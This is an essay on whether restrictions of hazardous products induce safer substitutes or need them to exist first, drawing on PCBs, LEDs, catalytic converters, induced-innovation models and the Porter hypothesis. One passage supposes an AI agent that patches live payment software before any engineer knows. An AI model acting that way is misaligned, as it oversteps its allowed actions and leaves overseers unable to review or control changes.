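# Whether bans induce safer substitutes or require them beforehand

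## The two claims and the terms they use

Since the 1960s, governments have restricted leaded petrol, the chemicals that once cooled refrigerators, and cars with dirty exhausts because they harm people or the environment. People still want to drive and to keep food cold, so each restriction raises the question of what will replace the old product, and when. Two claims about this recur in the history of environmental law, and both bear on current proposals to restrict AI. The inducement claim is that a restriction causes firms to develop the safer substitute. The substitute-first claim is that a restriction passes, or lasts, only if a workable substitute already exists.

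A government that accepts the inducement claim should restrict a hazardous product now, because firms have little reason to pay for a safer one while the hazardous one is legal and cheap. The substitute-first claim implies that the government should develop the alternative first, because the legislature would reject an early restriction or a later government would repeal it, and the effort would have been more useful in research.

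American officials have held both positions on car exhaust. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission-control devices on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers stated the substitute-first claim as a point of law, telling him he could not require the devices until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market", according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). By 1970 Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine was arguing that Congress should decide what public health required, even if "people and industries will be asked to do what seems to be impossible". Miller and Solomon (2009), in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*, call the older policy technology-following and Muskie's technology-forcing, and judge the older one a failure. Miller and Solomon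 both worked for an association of state air regulators, which was not neutral in the debate.

### Bans, standards and technology-forcing rules

A ban forbids making, selling or using something, either immediately or on a phase-out schedule. For example, the United States banned PCBs, toxic fluids used to insulate electrical equipment, at the end of the 1970s. A performance standard sets a required result but doesn't specify how to achieve it. One example in the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate-science panel, is a limit on the grams of carbon dioxide a power plant may emit per kilowatt-hour. A technology-forcing rule requires, by a deadline, a result that no technology on the market can yet deliver. The IPCC's example is an efficiency requirement for refrigerators that is slightly beyond what is feasible when the government announces it, some years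 before it takes effect.

The terms overlap because "ban" and "performance standard" describe what a rule forbids or requires, while "technology-forcing" describes how far the rule runs ahead of the technology available when it is adopted. A ban may therefore be technology-forcing or not. *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985) reviews ten American rules, including bans of both kinds. When regulators proposed to ban CFCs in aerosol cans and PCBs, there was substantial doubt that industry could comply, and new products followed. When they banned mercury compounds in oil-based paint in 1976, manufacturers mostly switched to organic compounds that already existed. The paper defines innovation as the first commercially successful use of a new technical idea, and diffusion as the later spread of that idea. By these definitions, the PCB ban led to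 innovation and the mercury ban to diffusion.

Ashford (1993), in *Understanding Technological Responses of Industrial Firms to Environmental Problems*, complained that "technology forcing" usually means making industry innovate but sometimes means making it adopt technology that others already use. Only the first sense, demanding something not yet on the market, is relevant to the inducement claim.

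A strict enough standard can also amount to a ban. The American limit on lead in household paint fell to 0.5 per cent by weight in 1973 and 0.06 per cent in 1977. The first limit ended the use of lead pigments, and the second ended the use of lead compounds that made paint dry faster.

The catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust, came from a standard, not a ban. Johnson (2016) points out in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* that the Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission limits that no existing technology could meet and let manufacturers choose the device. Carmakers could keep selling petrol cars, their main product, if they cleaned up the exhaust, so the converter is weaker evidence about what firms do when a government bans the product itself.

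### Grades of availability

Both claims depend on what it means for a substitute to exist, and people use "exist" and "available" to mean very different things. The Supreme Court of California had to choose between two meanings of "available" in *American Coatings v. South Coast Air etc. Dist* (2012). A regional air-quality district had adopted rules in 2002 that limited the polluting solvents in paints and coatings, and the limits took full effect in July 2006. State law required the district to mandate the "best available" technology. The paint makers argued that a technology is available only if it exists, or is ready to assemble, when the regulator makes the rule. The district argued that it is enough to expect the technology by the deadline. For two kinds of coating, the lower court had found no compliant product on the record, so the validity of those limits depended on the definition.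 The Supreme Court sided with the district, noting that the legislature had used the phrase "achieved in practice" for new sources of pollution but only "achievable" for existing ones such as paint.

Two meanings are not enough to describe the historical cases. A substitute can be known in principle, built as a working prototype, proven in use, competitive in cost and performance, or produced at scale. The LED light bulb has passed through all five stages.

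The white LED bulb was *known in principle* for about thirty years. Nick Holonyak of General Electric demonstrated red LEDs in 1962, but they served mainly as indicator lamps and in digital clocks, because white light also needed blue (Fortune, 2014). Three researchers in Japan supplied the blue LED in the early 1990s, which made a white bulb practical (National Geographic, 2014). For some years afterwards the bulb was little better than a *working prototype*, even when shops sold it. In 2008, when the US Department of Energy offered a prize for an LED replacement for the 60-watt bulb, most such bulbs were of poor quality, according to *L Prize® Competition Drives Technology Innovation and Energy Savings* (2024) by NETL, the government laboratory that helped run the contest.

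Philips entered 2,000 bulbs and won in August 2011, after what the Department of Energy describes as an 18-month evaluation, with stress tests under extreme conditions and trials in real buildings. The bulb was now *proven in use* but not yet *competitive*. Although it used less than 10 watts, estimates before it went on sale in April 2012 put its price at about $50, a hundred times that of an ordinary bulb. Judging by what households bought, LEDs seem to have become competitive later in the decade. The share of American households that lit their homes mostly with LEDs rose from 4 per cent in 2015 to 47 per cent in 2020, according to Electrical Contractor's *Bulb Ban Is Back*, while shops could still legally sell halogen bulbs, a slightly more efficient kind of incandescent. By then manufacturers were *producing at scale*. Virtually all general-purpose bulbs sold in the United States are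 now LEDs, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, a group that campaigns for efficiency rules.

In 2007 Congress told the Department of Energy to review its standards for light bulbs. If the department didn't finish in time, it had to prohibit the sale, from January 2020, of any general-purpose bulb that gave less than 45 lumens of light per watt, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *U.S. Department of Energy Withdraws Expanded General Service Lamp Definition*. Manufacturers never managed to make an incandescent bulb that efficient, as their trade association acknowledged in Green Building Advisor's *Energy Department Reverses Light Bulb Standards*, so this performance standard amounted to a ban on incandescent bulbs. The department halted the process in 2019, according to the trade publication Inside Lighting (2026). The prohibition took effect in July 2022,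 under a rule in the Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2022).

Dating the restriction to 2007 puts it before any good LED bulb, so a reader may credit the law with the bulb, while dating it to 2022 puts it after LEDs had won the market. Compact fluorescent lamps complicate both readings because they were already on sale in 2007 and could meet the 45-lumen limit, so Congress had a substitute available, though not the one that eventually won. The prize also makes it harder to credit the law with the LED bulb, since it was a subsidy that pushed in the same direction as the law.

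Technologies do not automatically progress from one grade to the next. Engineers commonly rate a technology on a nine-step readiness scale that NASA devised in the 1970s, on which the top step means full commercial operation. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that this scale ended too soon. In *Innovation needs in the Sustainable Development Scenario*, its analysts added a step for technologies that are competitive but not yet integrated into the energy system at scale, and another for those whose growth has become predictable. They also estimate that solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and LEDs each took 10 to 30 years to get from first prototype to market. Many technologies stall after reaching the market. Of the 640 in the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), about 115 are commercially available but undeployed, and almost 80 of those have been available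 for more than five years.

### When the claims contradict each other

One historian might hold that a restriction took a substitute from prototype to mass production, and another that the restriction passed only because the prototype existed. Both can be right. They contradict each other only if they mean the same grade. For example, one might credit the restriction with making the substitute competitive, while the other holds that legislators would not have voted for the restriction until the substitute was already competitive. Much of the argument over past bans is between people whose claims are compatible because they have different grades in mind.

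The inducement claim contains a little of the substitute-first claim. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, drew twelve conditions that favour innovation from the research literature, and one is that at least some of the regulated firms can see a promising technical path to cheaper compliance. Firms that see no such path respond in other ways, such as lobbying or going to court. If Hart is right, a restriction can move a substitute up the grades but will seldom create one from nothing.

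A substitute that exists when a ban passes does not necessarily support the substitute-first claim, because firms may have developed it in anticipation of the ban. American regulators began to monitor PCBs in 1968. Monsanto, the only American manufacturer, restricted its sales in 1970. In 1976, three years before the ban on manufacture, it gave notice that it would close its plant. Ashford and colleagues hold that Monsanto's departure, more than the later ban, drove customers to develop substitutes, and they attribute the departure to regulatory pressure. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, likewise found that the expectation of power-plant regulation stimulated invention in sulphur dioxide controls. A fair test of the inducement claim therefore has to measure from when firms first took the threat of a ban seriously, which is much harder to date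 than a vote.

### Research effort, competition and safety

Even a clear case of inducement may prove less than its supporters want. A restriction may increase research effort without producing a substitute that can compete, and a substitute that can compete may not be safer.

The sulphur dioxide case is encouraging on effort, since Taylor and colleagues concluded that regulation did more to induce invention than public spending on research did. But an invention can work and still find no buyers. When the United States moved to cut lead in petrol, engineers developed a trap that caught the lead in a car's exhaust. The trap worked, but it let through enough lead to ruin a catalytic converter, so it was useless once carmakers had adopted converters. The ban on CFCs in aerosol cans turned out better. Firms outside the chemical industry came up with a pump spray that needed no propellant and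 cost less than the CFC version.

The PCB substitutes show why safety needs separate treatment. The new fluids for capacitors, which store electric charge, burned more easily than PCBs, and manufacturers had to add a pressure switch to prevent explosions. Replacing a persistent poison with a fire risk was probably an improvement, but somebody had to check that it was.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, makes the same separation. Its members may exempt a use that is essential for health, safety or the functioning of society, but UNEP's *Decision IV/25* allows this only if no available alternative is technically feasible, economically feasible, and acceptable for the environment and health. An alternative that fails any one of these tests does not rule out the exemption.

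### AI agents and non-agentic systems

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little human direction. A non-agentic system answers, predicts or explains, but is not designed to pursue goals or act by itself. Scientist AI, a design from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit LawZero, is meant to be non-agentic.

A company might use AI to check its payment software for security flaws. A non-agentic system reads the code, reports that a function lets outsiders read customers' records, estimates how sure it is, and leaves an engineer to decide what to do. An AI agent given the same job finds the same flaw, then writes a fix, logs in to the live system and installs it, perhaps before any engineer knows about it.

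Many products fall in between. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent more broadly, as software that includes at least one AI model and takes actions within some environment. They distinguish agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, from autonomy, which is how far the designers let the system run without its user. Under their definitions, a system that can change the payment software but must first ask an engineer has considerable agency and little autonomy. A legislature could restrict agency by keeping such systems away from live software, or restrict autonomy by allowing them in but requiring a person to approve each change.

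The non-agentic system is only a partial substitute for the agent. It finds the flaw but leaves the repair to an employee, so whether it can compete depends on how much the company would pay to have the repair done overnight. It cannot break the live system by installing a bad fix, but it can still describe the flaw to a thief.

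## Induced innovation and the Porter hypothesis

The inducement claim predates modern environmental law. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes relatively more expensive, inventors try to use less of it. If wages rise and the price of machinery does not, factory owners gain more from inventions that save labour than from those that save machinery, so inventors concentrate on saving labour. Economists call this induced innovation.

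The argument applies to pollution once polluting costs the firm money. A factory that can dump used solvent into a river for free has no reason to pay for research into using less. A tax on each litre dumped gives it a reason, and so does a limit on dumping, because the factory must then pay for treatment. Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, credit Milliman and Prince (1989) with formalising the idea that regulation raises a firm's costs and that the firm can lower them again by inventing a cheaper way to comply.

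Hicks wrote about prices, and in the late 1990s the economist Daron Acemoglu added market size, since an invention with more customers justifies more research. The expanded theory is called directed technical change. Market size matters a lot for bans because a ban sends every customer of the old product to whoever can offer an alternative.

### When a temporary push is enough

The theory also bears on how long a government has to keep up the pressure. The best-known treatment is *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, by Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (working paper 2009, published 2012). In their model, an economy produces goods using a clean input and a dirty one, such as wind and coal power. The dirty input damages the environment, which recovers slowly and collapses if the damage goes too far. Each year, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty machines. A scientist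 who succeeds makes one machine more productive and earns a monopoly profit on it for a year, so research goes wherever scientists expect to earn more.

Dugoua and Moscona split that choice into four factors. Scientists prefer the field where research is more likely to succeed and the field with the larger market. They also prefer the field that is already more productive, because a 10 per cent improvement to a good machine is worth more than the same improvement to a poor one. But prices favour the less productive field, because its output is expensive and an improvement there saves buyers more.

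Which pull wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, written ε, which measures how readily buyers swap one input for the other. If ε is 3, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of the dirty input makes buyers use about 3 per cent less of it relative to the clean one. Whenever ε is above 1, the advantages of the leading field outweigh the price effect. If research is equally likely to succeed in both fields, the expected profit from clean research, as a fraction of the profit from dirty research, is roughly

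(Ac/Ad)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

where Ac and Ad are the productivities of clean and dirty technology and α is the share of machines in production costs. Suppose that α is one third, ε is 3, and clean technology is half as productive as dirty. The exponent is then 4/3, and a scientist who works on clean machines can expect about 40 per cent of what a colleague earns on dirty ones. Everyone works on dirty machines, the gap widens, and next year the clean field is less attractive still. Without a policy to redirect research, the environment eventually collapses.

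A subsidy that multiplies the profit from clean research by a little over 2.5 moves all the scientists from dirty machines to clean ones, so dirty technology stops improving. Once clean technology has caught up, clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy, and the government can withdraw it. The subsidy may still have to last a generation. If clean technology starts half as productive and improves by 2 per cent a year, it takes 35 years to catch up. Delaying the subsidy makes this period longer, because dirty technology improves in the meantime.

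Catching up is not always enough, however. Better clean technology replaces some of the dirty input, but it also makes the economy richer, which raises demand for everything, including the dirty input. Wind farms can replace coal plants, for example, but people who save money on electricity may spend it on flights. The replacement effect is larger when ε is above 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when α is one third. In the model, once clean technology is far ahead, dirty output moves in proportion to Ac raised to the power 1 − (1 − α)ε. If ε is 3, that power is −1, and each doubling of clean productivity halves dirty output. If ε is 1.2, the power is 0.2, and each doubling raises dirty output by about 15 per cent, even though all research is now clean. When ε is below the threshold, a temporary push therefore only delays the disaster, and the government has to restrain the dirty input permanently.

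How closely the substitute can replace the old product affects whether a ban's effects outlast its repeal. If the substitute is close, a later government can repeal the ban after the substitute has caught up and little will change, because neither researchers nor most buyers have a reason to go back. If the substitute is poor, the old product returns with the repeal. In the model, the economy can produce without any dirty input only if ε is above 1. At 1 or below, a complete ban would bring output to zero.

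Empirical estimates of ε are fairly encouraging. Papageorgiou and co-authors (2017, summarised by Dugoua and Moscona) used data from 26 countries and estimated the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy inputs at two to three, depending on the sector. But Jo and Miftakhova (2024) argue that the elasticity rises as clean technology takes a larger share and becomes more capable. On their view, it is lowest at the start, when legislators are deciding whether to restrict the old product. An average for energy is therefore weak evidence about a product whose only substitute is a prototype.

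Other work suggests that a short push is less likely to be enough. Clean inventions often build on dirty ones (Tesla's first prototype was a petrol car with batteries in place of its engine), and when they do, clean research takes longer to become self-sustaining than in the original model. A partly clean product can also discourage research on cleaner ones. Dugoua and Moscona describe research on the American shale gas boom, which gave power companies a cheap fuel cleaner than coal. Patenting in clean energy fell, and the researchers' model implies that American emissions rose in the long run. A rule that an intermediate product can satisfy might therefore reduce research on a better one.

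Countries also differ in what they restrict. Acemoglu and colleagues found that if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes, regulation in rich countries alone may be enough to avoid a disaster. But Hémous (2016) argued that when one country regulates alone, trade can shift dirty production and dirty research to countries that don't regulate.

In all these models the government can fund research as well as impose restrictions, and economists disagree about how much each contributes. In 2016, Acemoglu and other co-authors fitted a model to American data and recommended a large early subsidy for clean research together with a carbon tax. Rob Hart (not the Hart of the twelve conditions) found in 2019 that a carbon price alone achieves about 91 per cent of the benefit of using both, while subsidies alone achieve 36 per cent. His result supports the inducement claim more strongly than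 theirs.

### What the patent studies measured

Economists usually test induced innovation by counting patents, because patent offices date inventions and sort them by technology. They usually report an elasticity, the percentage change in patents associated with a 1 per cent change in a price. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023) reports that Popp (2002) found an elasticity of energy technology patents to energy prices of 0.060 in the short run and 0.354 in the long run. A 10 per cent rise in energy prices would therefore raise patenting by about 0.6 per cent at first and 3.5 per cent in the long run.

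Aghion and co-authors (2016) found a much stronger response among carmakers and their suppliers. They divided car patents into clean ones and dirty ones, which concern the combustion engine. Because each firm faces different fuel prices in different countries, they averaged those prices, giving most weight to the countries where the firm files most of its patents. Dugoua reports an elasticity of clean patents with respect to the fuel price of between 0.843 and 0.970, so a 10 per cent price rise is associated with 8 to 10 per cent more clean patents. Dirty patents fall as the price rises. The response may look stronger than in Popp's work partly because a field with few patents can grow quickly in percentage terms.

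They also found the self-reinforcement that the theory assumes. Firms exposed to more earlier clean patents, whether their own or other firms', produced more clean patents, and the same was true of dirty patents. In a simulation, fuel prices would have had to be 20 per cent higher for the stock of clean knowledge to overtake the dirty stock by the 2020s. That is a modest increase for such a large change, though the result depends on estimates from past prices holding for decades.

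How far this supports the inducement claim depends on what patents are evidence of. A patent shows that a substitute is known in principle, and perhaps that someone has built a prototype, but it is not evidence of the higher grades of availability. Nemet (2009), whom Dugoua and Moscona cite on this point, argued that growing demand for wind power led only to incremental improvements. In *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2025) studied how individual inventors responded to changes in the price of natural gas, and found that the extra clean patents came mainly from people who already worked on clean electricity. If that holds generally, a restriction will induce more innovation in a field with a few hundred specialists than in one with a dozen.

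A ban is also a much bigger shock than the price changes behind these elasticities. Nobody knows whether a relationship estimated from fuel price changes of a tenth or a third still applies when the price becomes effectively infinite. The response may be larger because substitutes could capture the whole market, or smaller because researchers run out of ideas. Dugoua compared patents on CFC substitutes with the steep price rises that analysts expected from limits on CFCs, and her more cautious estimate implies an elasticity of 0.14 to 0.27, in the same range as Popp's.

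Some theorists nevertheless expect bans to spur investment in alternatives where prices fail to. If the old technology has large factories, a mature supply network and infrastructure built around it, a moderate tax may leave the alternative unprofitable, so nobody invests in it. A ban on new sales guarantees demand for the alternative and changes what firms expect of the market. The argument remains mostly theoretical, and Dugoua and Moscona find it in recent work by Yeh and colleagues (2021) and by Ambec and De Donder (2022).

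### Three versions of the Porter hypothesis

Induced innovation implies that regulation will change what firms research, but it leaves open whether the firms end up better or worse off. In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued that they could be better off, and in 1995 he and Claas van der Linde made the case at length. They gave the example of 3M, which had to cut its solvent emissions by 90 per cent and found a way to avoid solvents altogether by coating its products with water-based solutions. In the 29 chemical plants they studied, such improvements took little investment and quickly paid for themselves, as Hart recounts.

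Porter's explanation was that managers have limited attention. They spend it on running existing processes well and seldom ask whether a different process would be cheaper until a new rule forces them to. He also argued that if other countries later adopt similar rules, firms from the country that regulated early will already have the technology to sell abroad. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) restates this argument.

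Jaffe and Palmer (1997) divided the hypothesis into three versions that researchers still use. In the weak version, environmental regulation causes innovation that would not otherwise have happened. In the narrow version, flexible rules do this better than rigid ones. Many economists now take "flexible" to mean taxes and tradable permits, although a performance standard also lets firms choose their method. In the strong version, the innovation saves or earns the firm at least as much as the rule costs it.

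The weak version can be true when the strong one is false. In a hypothetical case, a company can develop a water-based coating for $10 million that will save it $6 million in solvent. The project would lose $4 million, so the company doesn't pursue it. Then a rule requires the company to cut emissions, which it could do by installing filters for $8 million. The coating is now the cheaper way to comply, at a net cost of $4 million, so the company develops it. The rule has caused an innovation but left the company $4 million poorer.

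For the strong version to hold, the coating would have to save more than $10 million, in which case it is unclear why the company hadn't already developed it. Economists usually object that competition keeps firms from overlooking profitable projects, and if a firm has overlooked none, a rule that narrows its choices cannot make it richer. Hart calls this the "no free lunch" view and contrasts it with that of management scholars, who see firms as acting out of habit.

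Palmer, Oates and Portney pressed the objection in 1995. Porter's supporters could cite the finding that American environmental rules had not noticeably harmed American manufacturers, and credit savings from innovation. Lee and colleagues report that Palmer and her co-authors attributed the finding not to innovation but to compliance being a small part of most firms' costs and rules in other rich countries being not much laxer.

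The objection is persuasive about the average firm, but it doesn't refute the 3M example. Large companies overlook things, and a manager who had never costed a water-based coating could easily have been wrong about it. Porter's cases can't establish how often this happens, because he was looking for successes.

### The evidence for each version

The recent reviews agree more about innovation than about profit. Dugoua and Moscona call the weak version well established and the evidence for the strong version mixed. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, examined the 84 most cited papers from 2016 to 2022. Researchers tested and confirmed the weak version most often, and they rejected the strong and narrow versions much more often than the weak one. This tally shows what the most influential research has tended to find, but it gives a large, careful study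 the same weight as a small one, and the papers use many different measures of innovation and productivity.

*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018), an earlier and larger meta-analysis, pooled the results of 103 publications. It examined competitiveness, the subject of the strong version, and found "considerable heterogeneity". Hart suggests that the method affects the results. Studies that compare firms at one moment tend to find no gain, while those that follow managers over several years often find savings that cover part of the cost.

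A rise in an industry's average productivity is not enough to support the Porter hypothesis, which is about individual firms. An OECD study of the strong and narrow versions points out that a rule can drive weak firms out of an industry and shift production to better ones, which raises the average even if no surviving firm has become more productive. Lu and Pless, in *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?*, describe the firm-level evidence as "surprisingly sparse and inconclusive" and note that most of it comes from developed countries.

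Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, found that environmental taxes raised both productivity and research spending in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones. Their data cover 48 countries, 30 of them developed, from 1995 to 2021. High taxes might simply be more common in productive countries, so they used each country's past carbon emissions to predict its taxes. This method works only if past emissions have no other connection with productivity, which is hard to believe because emissions also reflect how much industry a country has.

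The narrow version has the best theoretical case but surprisingly weak empirical support. A firm that must cut its emissions by 40 tonnes gains nothing from cutting a forty-first, while a firm that pays a tax of $50 a tonne saves $50 for each further tonne it cuts, so it has a reason to keep innovating. Yet *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector* (Herzer 2025) cites studies using the OECD's index of policy strictness in which strict standards and similar rules are associated with more green patents, while taxes and permits are not. In one of these studies (Prokop and colleagues 2023), strict market-based policies are even associated with fewer green patents. These are correlations, and governments may well choose standards where they already expect industry to innovate.

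Experience with tradable permits is mixed too. After the United States introduced them for sulphur dioxide in 1990, many power plants complied by buying lower-sulphur coal, which required no new technology. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) found that the European carbon market increased low-carbon patenting among the firms it covered, but Calel (2020) concluded that such schemes mainly encourage firms to adopt existing technology. Chen, Brockway and colleagues (2025) undertook a systematic review, *The impact of emissions trading systems on technological innovation*, partly because earlier reviews had reached different conclusions.

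The weak support for the narrow version leaves open the possibility that bans induce innovation. Bans and performance standards are not market-based, so if only taxes and permits induced innovation, the inducement claim would fail for most of the restrictions that governments adopt.

The inducement claim depends on the weak version and does not require the strong one. A government may reasonably ban a poison even if the substitute costs more, provided the substitute exists and the harm avoided is worth the expense. However, the weak version is not quite sufficient, because it would be true even if the innovation did nothing for safety. Volkswagen's engineers, for instance, responded to limits on diesel exhaust by developing software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test.

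The strong version of the hypothesis matters more to politics because firms that expected to profit from a restriction would not oppose it, and legislators would have much less need for the reassurance of a finished substitute. The evidence suggests that firms will usually expect a restriction to lower their profits.

### A firm and a legislature that wait for each other

The discussion so far has assumed that legislatures pass restrictions without considering what firms will do. In practice, legislators consider whether a substitute is coming, and firms consider whether legislators are serious about the restriction, so each side's best decision depends on what it expects the other to do. A small model with invented figures shows the consequences.

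A firm that does not sell the hazardous product is thinking of developing a substitute. Research costs K and succeeds with probability s. If it succeeds and the ban holds, the firm earns V. If it succeeds but there is no ban, the firm earns only W, because the hazardous product is still on sale and cheaper. With p as the chance that the ban holds, the firm invests if

s[pV + (1 − p)W] > K

Suppose an investment costs K = 100 and succeeds with probability s = 0.6. A success is worth V = 400 with probability p and W = 20 otherwise, so its expected value is 20 + 380p. The firm invests if this exceeds 100/0.6, or about 166.7, which requires p to be above about 0.39.

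The legislature values the harm that a ban would prevent at 300. The ban costs society 100 if people can switch to a substitute and 500 if they cannot, so its net value is 200 with a substitute and −200 without one. If q is the chance of a substitute, the expected net value of the ban is 400q − 200, and the legislature passes it only if q is above 0.5.

The value of q is 0.6 if the firm invests and zero if it doesn't. The table shows each side's expected result when both decide at the same time.

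| | Legislature passes the ban | Legislature does not pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | Firm +140, legislature +40 | Firm −88, legislature 0 |
| Firm does not invest | Firm 0, legislature −200 | Firm 0, legislature 0 |

Two of the four outcomes are stable. If the firm invests and the ban passes, neither side would change its decision alone, because the firm would give up 140 by not investing and the legislature would give up 40 by voting the ban down. If the firm doesn't invest and there is no ban, neither side would change its decision alone either, because the firm would lose 88 by investing and the legislature would lose 200 by passing the ban. Both prefer the outcome with the ban, but they can still remain in the one without it.

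An observer of the stuck outcome would find plenty of support for the substitute-first claim. No substitute exists, legislators cite its absence as their reason for voting no, and no firms are working on one. Yet a ban that everybody believed in would still produce a substitute three times in five. Where the ban has passed, an observer would find firms doing research because of it and would credit the inducement claim. The two cases have the same technology and costs and differ only in expectations. Smulders and Zhou (2025), whom Dugoua and Moscona cite, reach a similar result for whole economies, finding that when clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes, expectations alone can determine which one prevails.

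The firm will invest if it thinks a lasting ban is at least 39 per cent likely. The legislature needs at least a 50 per cent chance of a substitute, and since research succeeds 60 per cent of the time, it must be at least 83 per cent sure that the firm will invest (0.5 divided by 0.6). With these figures, a deadlock is more likely to come from legislators' doubts than from the firm's.

Changing the figures shows where each claim holds without qualification. Suppose research succeeds only 40 per cent of the time. The firm would still invest if it were sure of the ban, since 0.4 times 400 is more than 100, but the legislature would not pass the ban even if it were sure of the investment. The only stable outcome is no ban and no substitute, and the substitute-first claim is correct until the research becomes more likely to succeed. Now suppose instead that the substitute would earn 200 without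 any ban. The firm then invests regardless, and the ban passes but induces nothing. Inducement in the full sense is possible only between these cases, where the research is promising but unprofitable without a ban.

A government has several ways out of the deadlock. It can pay for the research, but without any prospect of a ban the firm expects to earn only 12, so the government would have to cover more than 88 of the 100 cost. It can also encourage competitors. If two firms invest, succeed or fail independently, and split the market when both succeed, each can expect to earn 168 on its investment of 100, and the chance of at least one substitute rises to 0.84. Alternatively, the legislature can vote first. If the firm is certain that the vote will stand, it will invest, and a legislature that foresees this will pass the ban.

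The difficulty is making the ban certain. Research fails two times in five, and everyone can foresee that the legislature would then be tempted to repeal a ban that does more harm than good. This need not deter the firm in the example, because it earns nothing from failed research in any case. The firm needs the ban to survive only if the research succeeds, and the legislature would then have every reason to keep it.

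Unlike a newcomer, the maker of the hazardous product has existing profits to protect. Suppose that it earns H from the old product for as long as that product is legal, and that no rival is looking for a substitute. If the ban is certain, the company loses H whatever it does, and it invests because an expected gain of 140 is better than nothing. If the legislature will give way whenever no substitute appears, the company can keep H by doing no research. Investing brings an average of 240 from the substitute, plus H in the two cases out of five where the research fails, less the cost of 100. This is better than keeping H for certain only if H is below about 233, so a company that earns more than that from the old product does better not to invest. A legislature that depends on existing manufacturers for a substitute therefore has more to lose from appearing flexible than one that can count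 on newcomers.

Evidence from actual policies suggests that p, the firm's confidence in the rule, matters. Basaglia and co-authors (2025) built an index of newspaper articles about uncertain climate policy. Dugoua and Moscona report that when the index rose, firms in carbon-intensive industries cut investment, research spending and clean patenting, most of all when they expected governments to weaken the rules. Newspapers may write more about uncertainty in bad economic times, when firms cut research anyway, but a study of a single regulation found a similar effect. While the United States was introducing limits on mercury and other toxic emissions, firms came to think enforcement much less likely, and many put off the investments they needed to comply (Gowrisankaran and co-authors, 2025). Hart's twelve conditions also include that enforcement be credible and that firms not expect courts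 or legislators to relax the rule.

A legislature that cannot credibly promise a complete ban may be able to credibly promise a smaller restriction. Dugoua argues that governments sign environmental agreements when they expect compliance to be cheap, even if they don't yet have the technology. A modest binding limit prompts some research, which lowers the expected cost of going further, and governments can then agree on a stricter limit that they would have rejected at the start. The Dutch carbon tax similarly began low and rose as firms adjusted and clean technology became cheaper. This approach suits pollutants that a country can cut in stages. It is harder to apply where a small remaining quantity can do most of the damage, because a modest first limit then adds little safety while the substitute is being developed.

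## Catalytic converters: a standard set before the technology worked

On 31 December 1970 the United States amended its Clean Air Act to require far cleaner cars than anyone was selling. Car exhaust contains carbon monoxide, which is poisonous, as well as hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and nitrogen oxides, which react in sunlight to form smog. From the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed. From 1976 they also had to emit 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned these percentages into limits of 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide, 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles.

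Carmakers had been studying catalytic converters since the 1950s, so the technology was not entirely new when Congress set its emission limits. Most new American cars had converters by the 1975 model year, less than five years after the law passed, but the 1975 cars did not have to meet those limits.

Congress itself doubted that the industry could comply, so it allowed the EPA to postpone the 1975 limits by one year if four conditions held. Judge Leventhal (1973) listed them in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, a case carmakers brought against the agency. The delay had to be essential to the public interest, the companies had to have made every effort in good faith to comply, they had to establish that effective technology was not available, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences must not have indicated otherwise.

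### A prototype without a buyer

*Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, describes how chemical companies in the 1950s already sold catalytic converters for uses other than cars. The carmakers' joint research group tested some on cars and reported in 1957 that converters were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons from exhaust. It also warned not to expect them soon, because they were bulky, ran hot and warmed up slowly. California could require exhaust controls only after certifying that practical devices existed. In 1964 it approved three converters from chemical companies and their partners, but the carmakers met the state's standard by adjusting their engines instead.

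The 1964 standard was much weaker than the one Congress set in 1970. In 1970 the converter was a working prototype for cars, and nobody had shown that it could remove enough pollution or last for 50,000 miles. A converter that could also reduce nitrogen oxides was little more than a theoretical possibility.

Converters had advanced little in thirteen years, partly because a driver who bought one would breathe the same air as neighbours who did not. In 1967 the cabinet secretary responsible for air pollution told the Senate that the technology had "tended to meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". Two years later the Department of Justice sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls, and the companies settled. The settlement does not prove the allegation, but given the slow progress, converters probably would not have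 reached most new cars by 1975 without a law.

### How the converters work

The first converters on American cars were oxidation catalysts. Exhaust flows through a canister that holds a ceramic honeycomb, or a bed of ceramic pellets, coated with platinum or a similar metal. On the metal's surface, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. For carbon monoxide the reaction is

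2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

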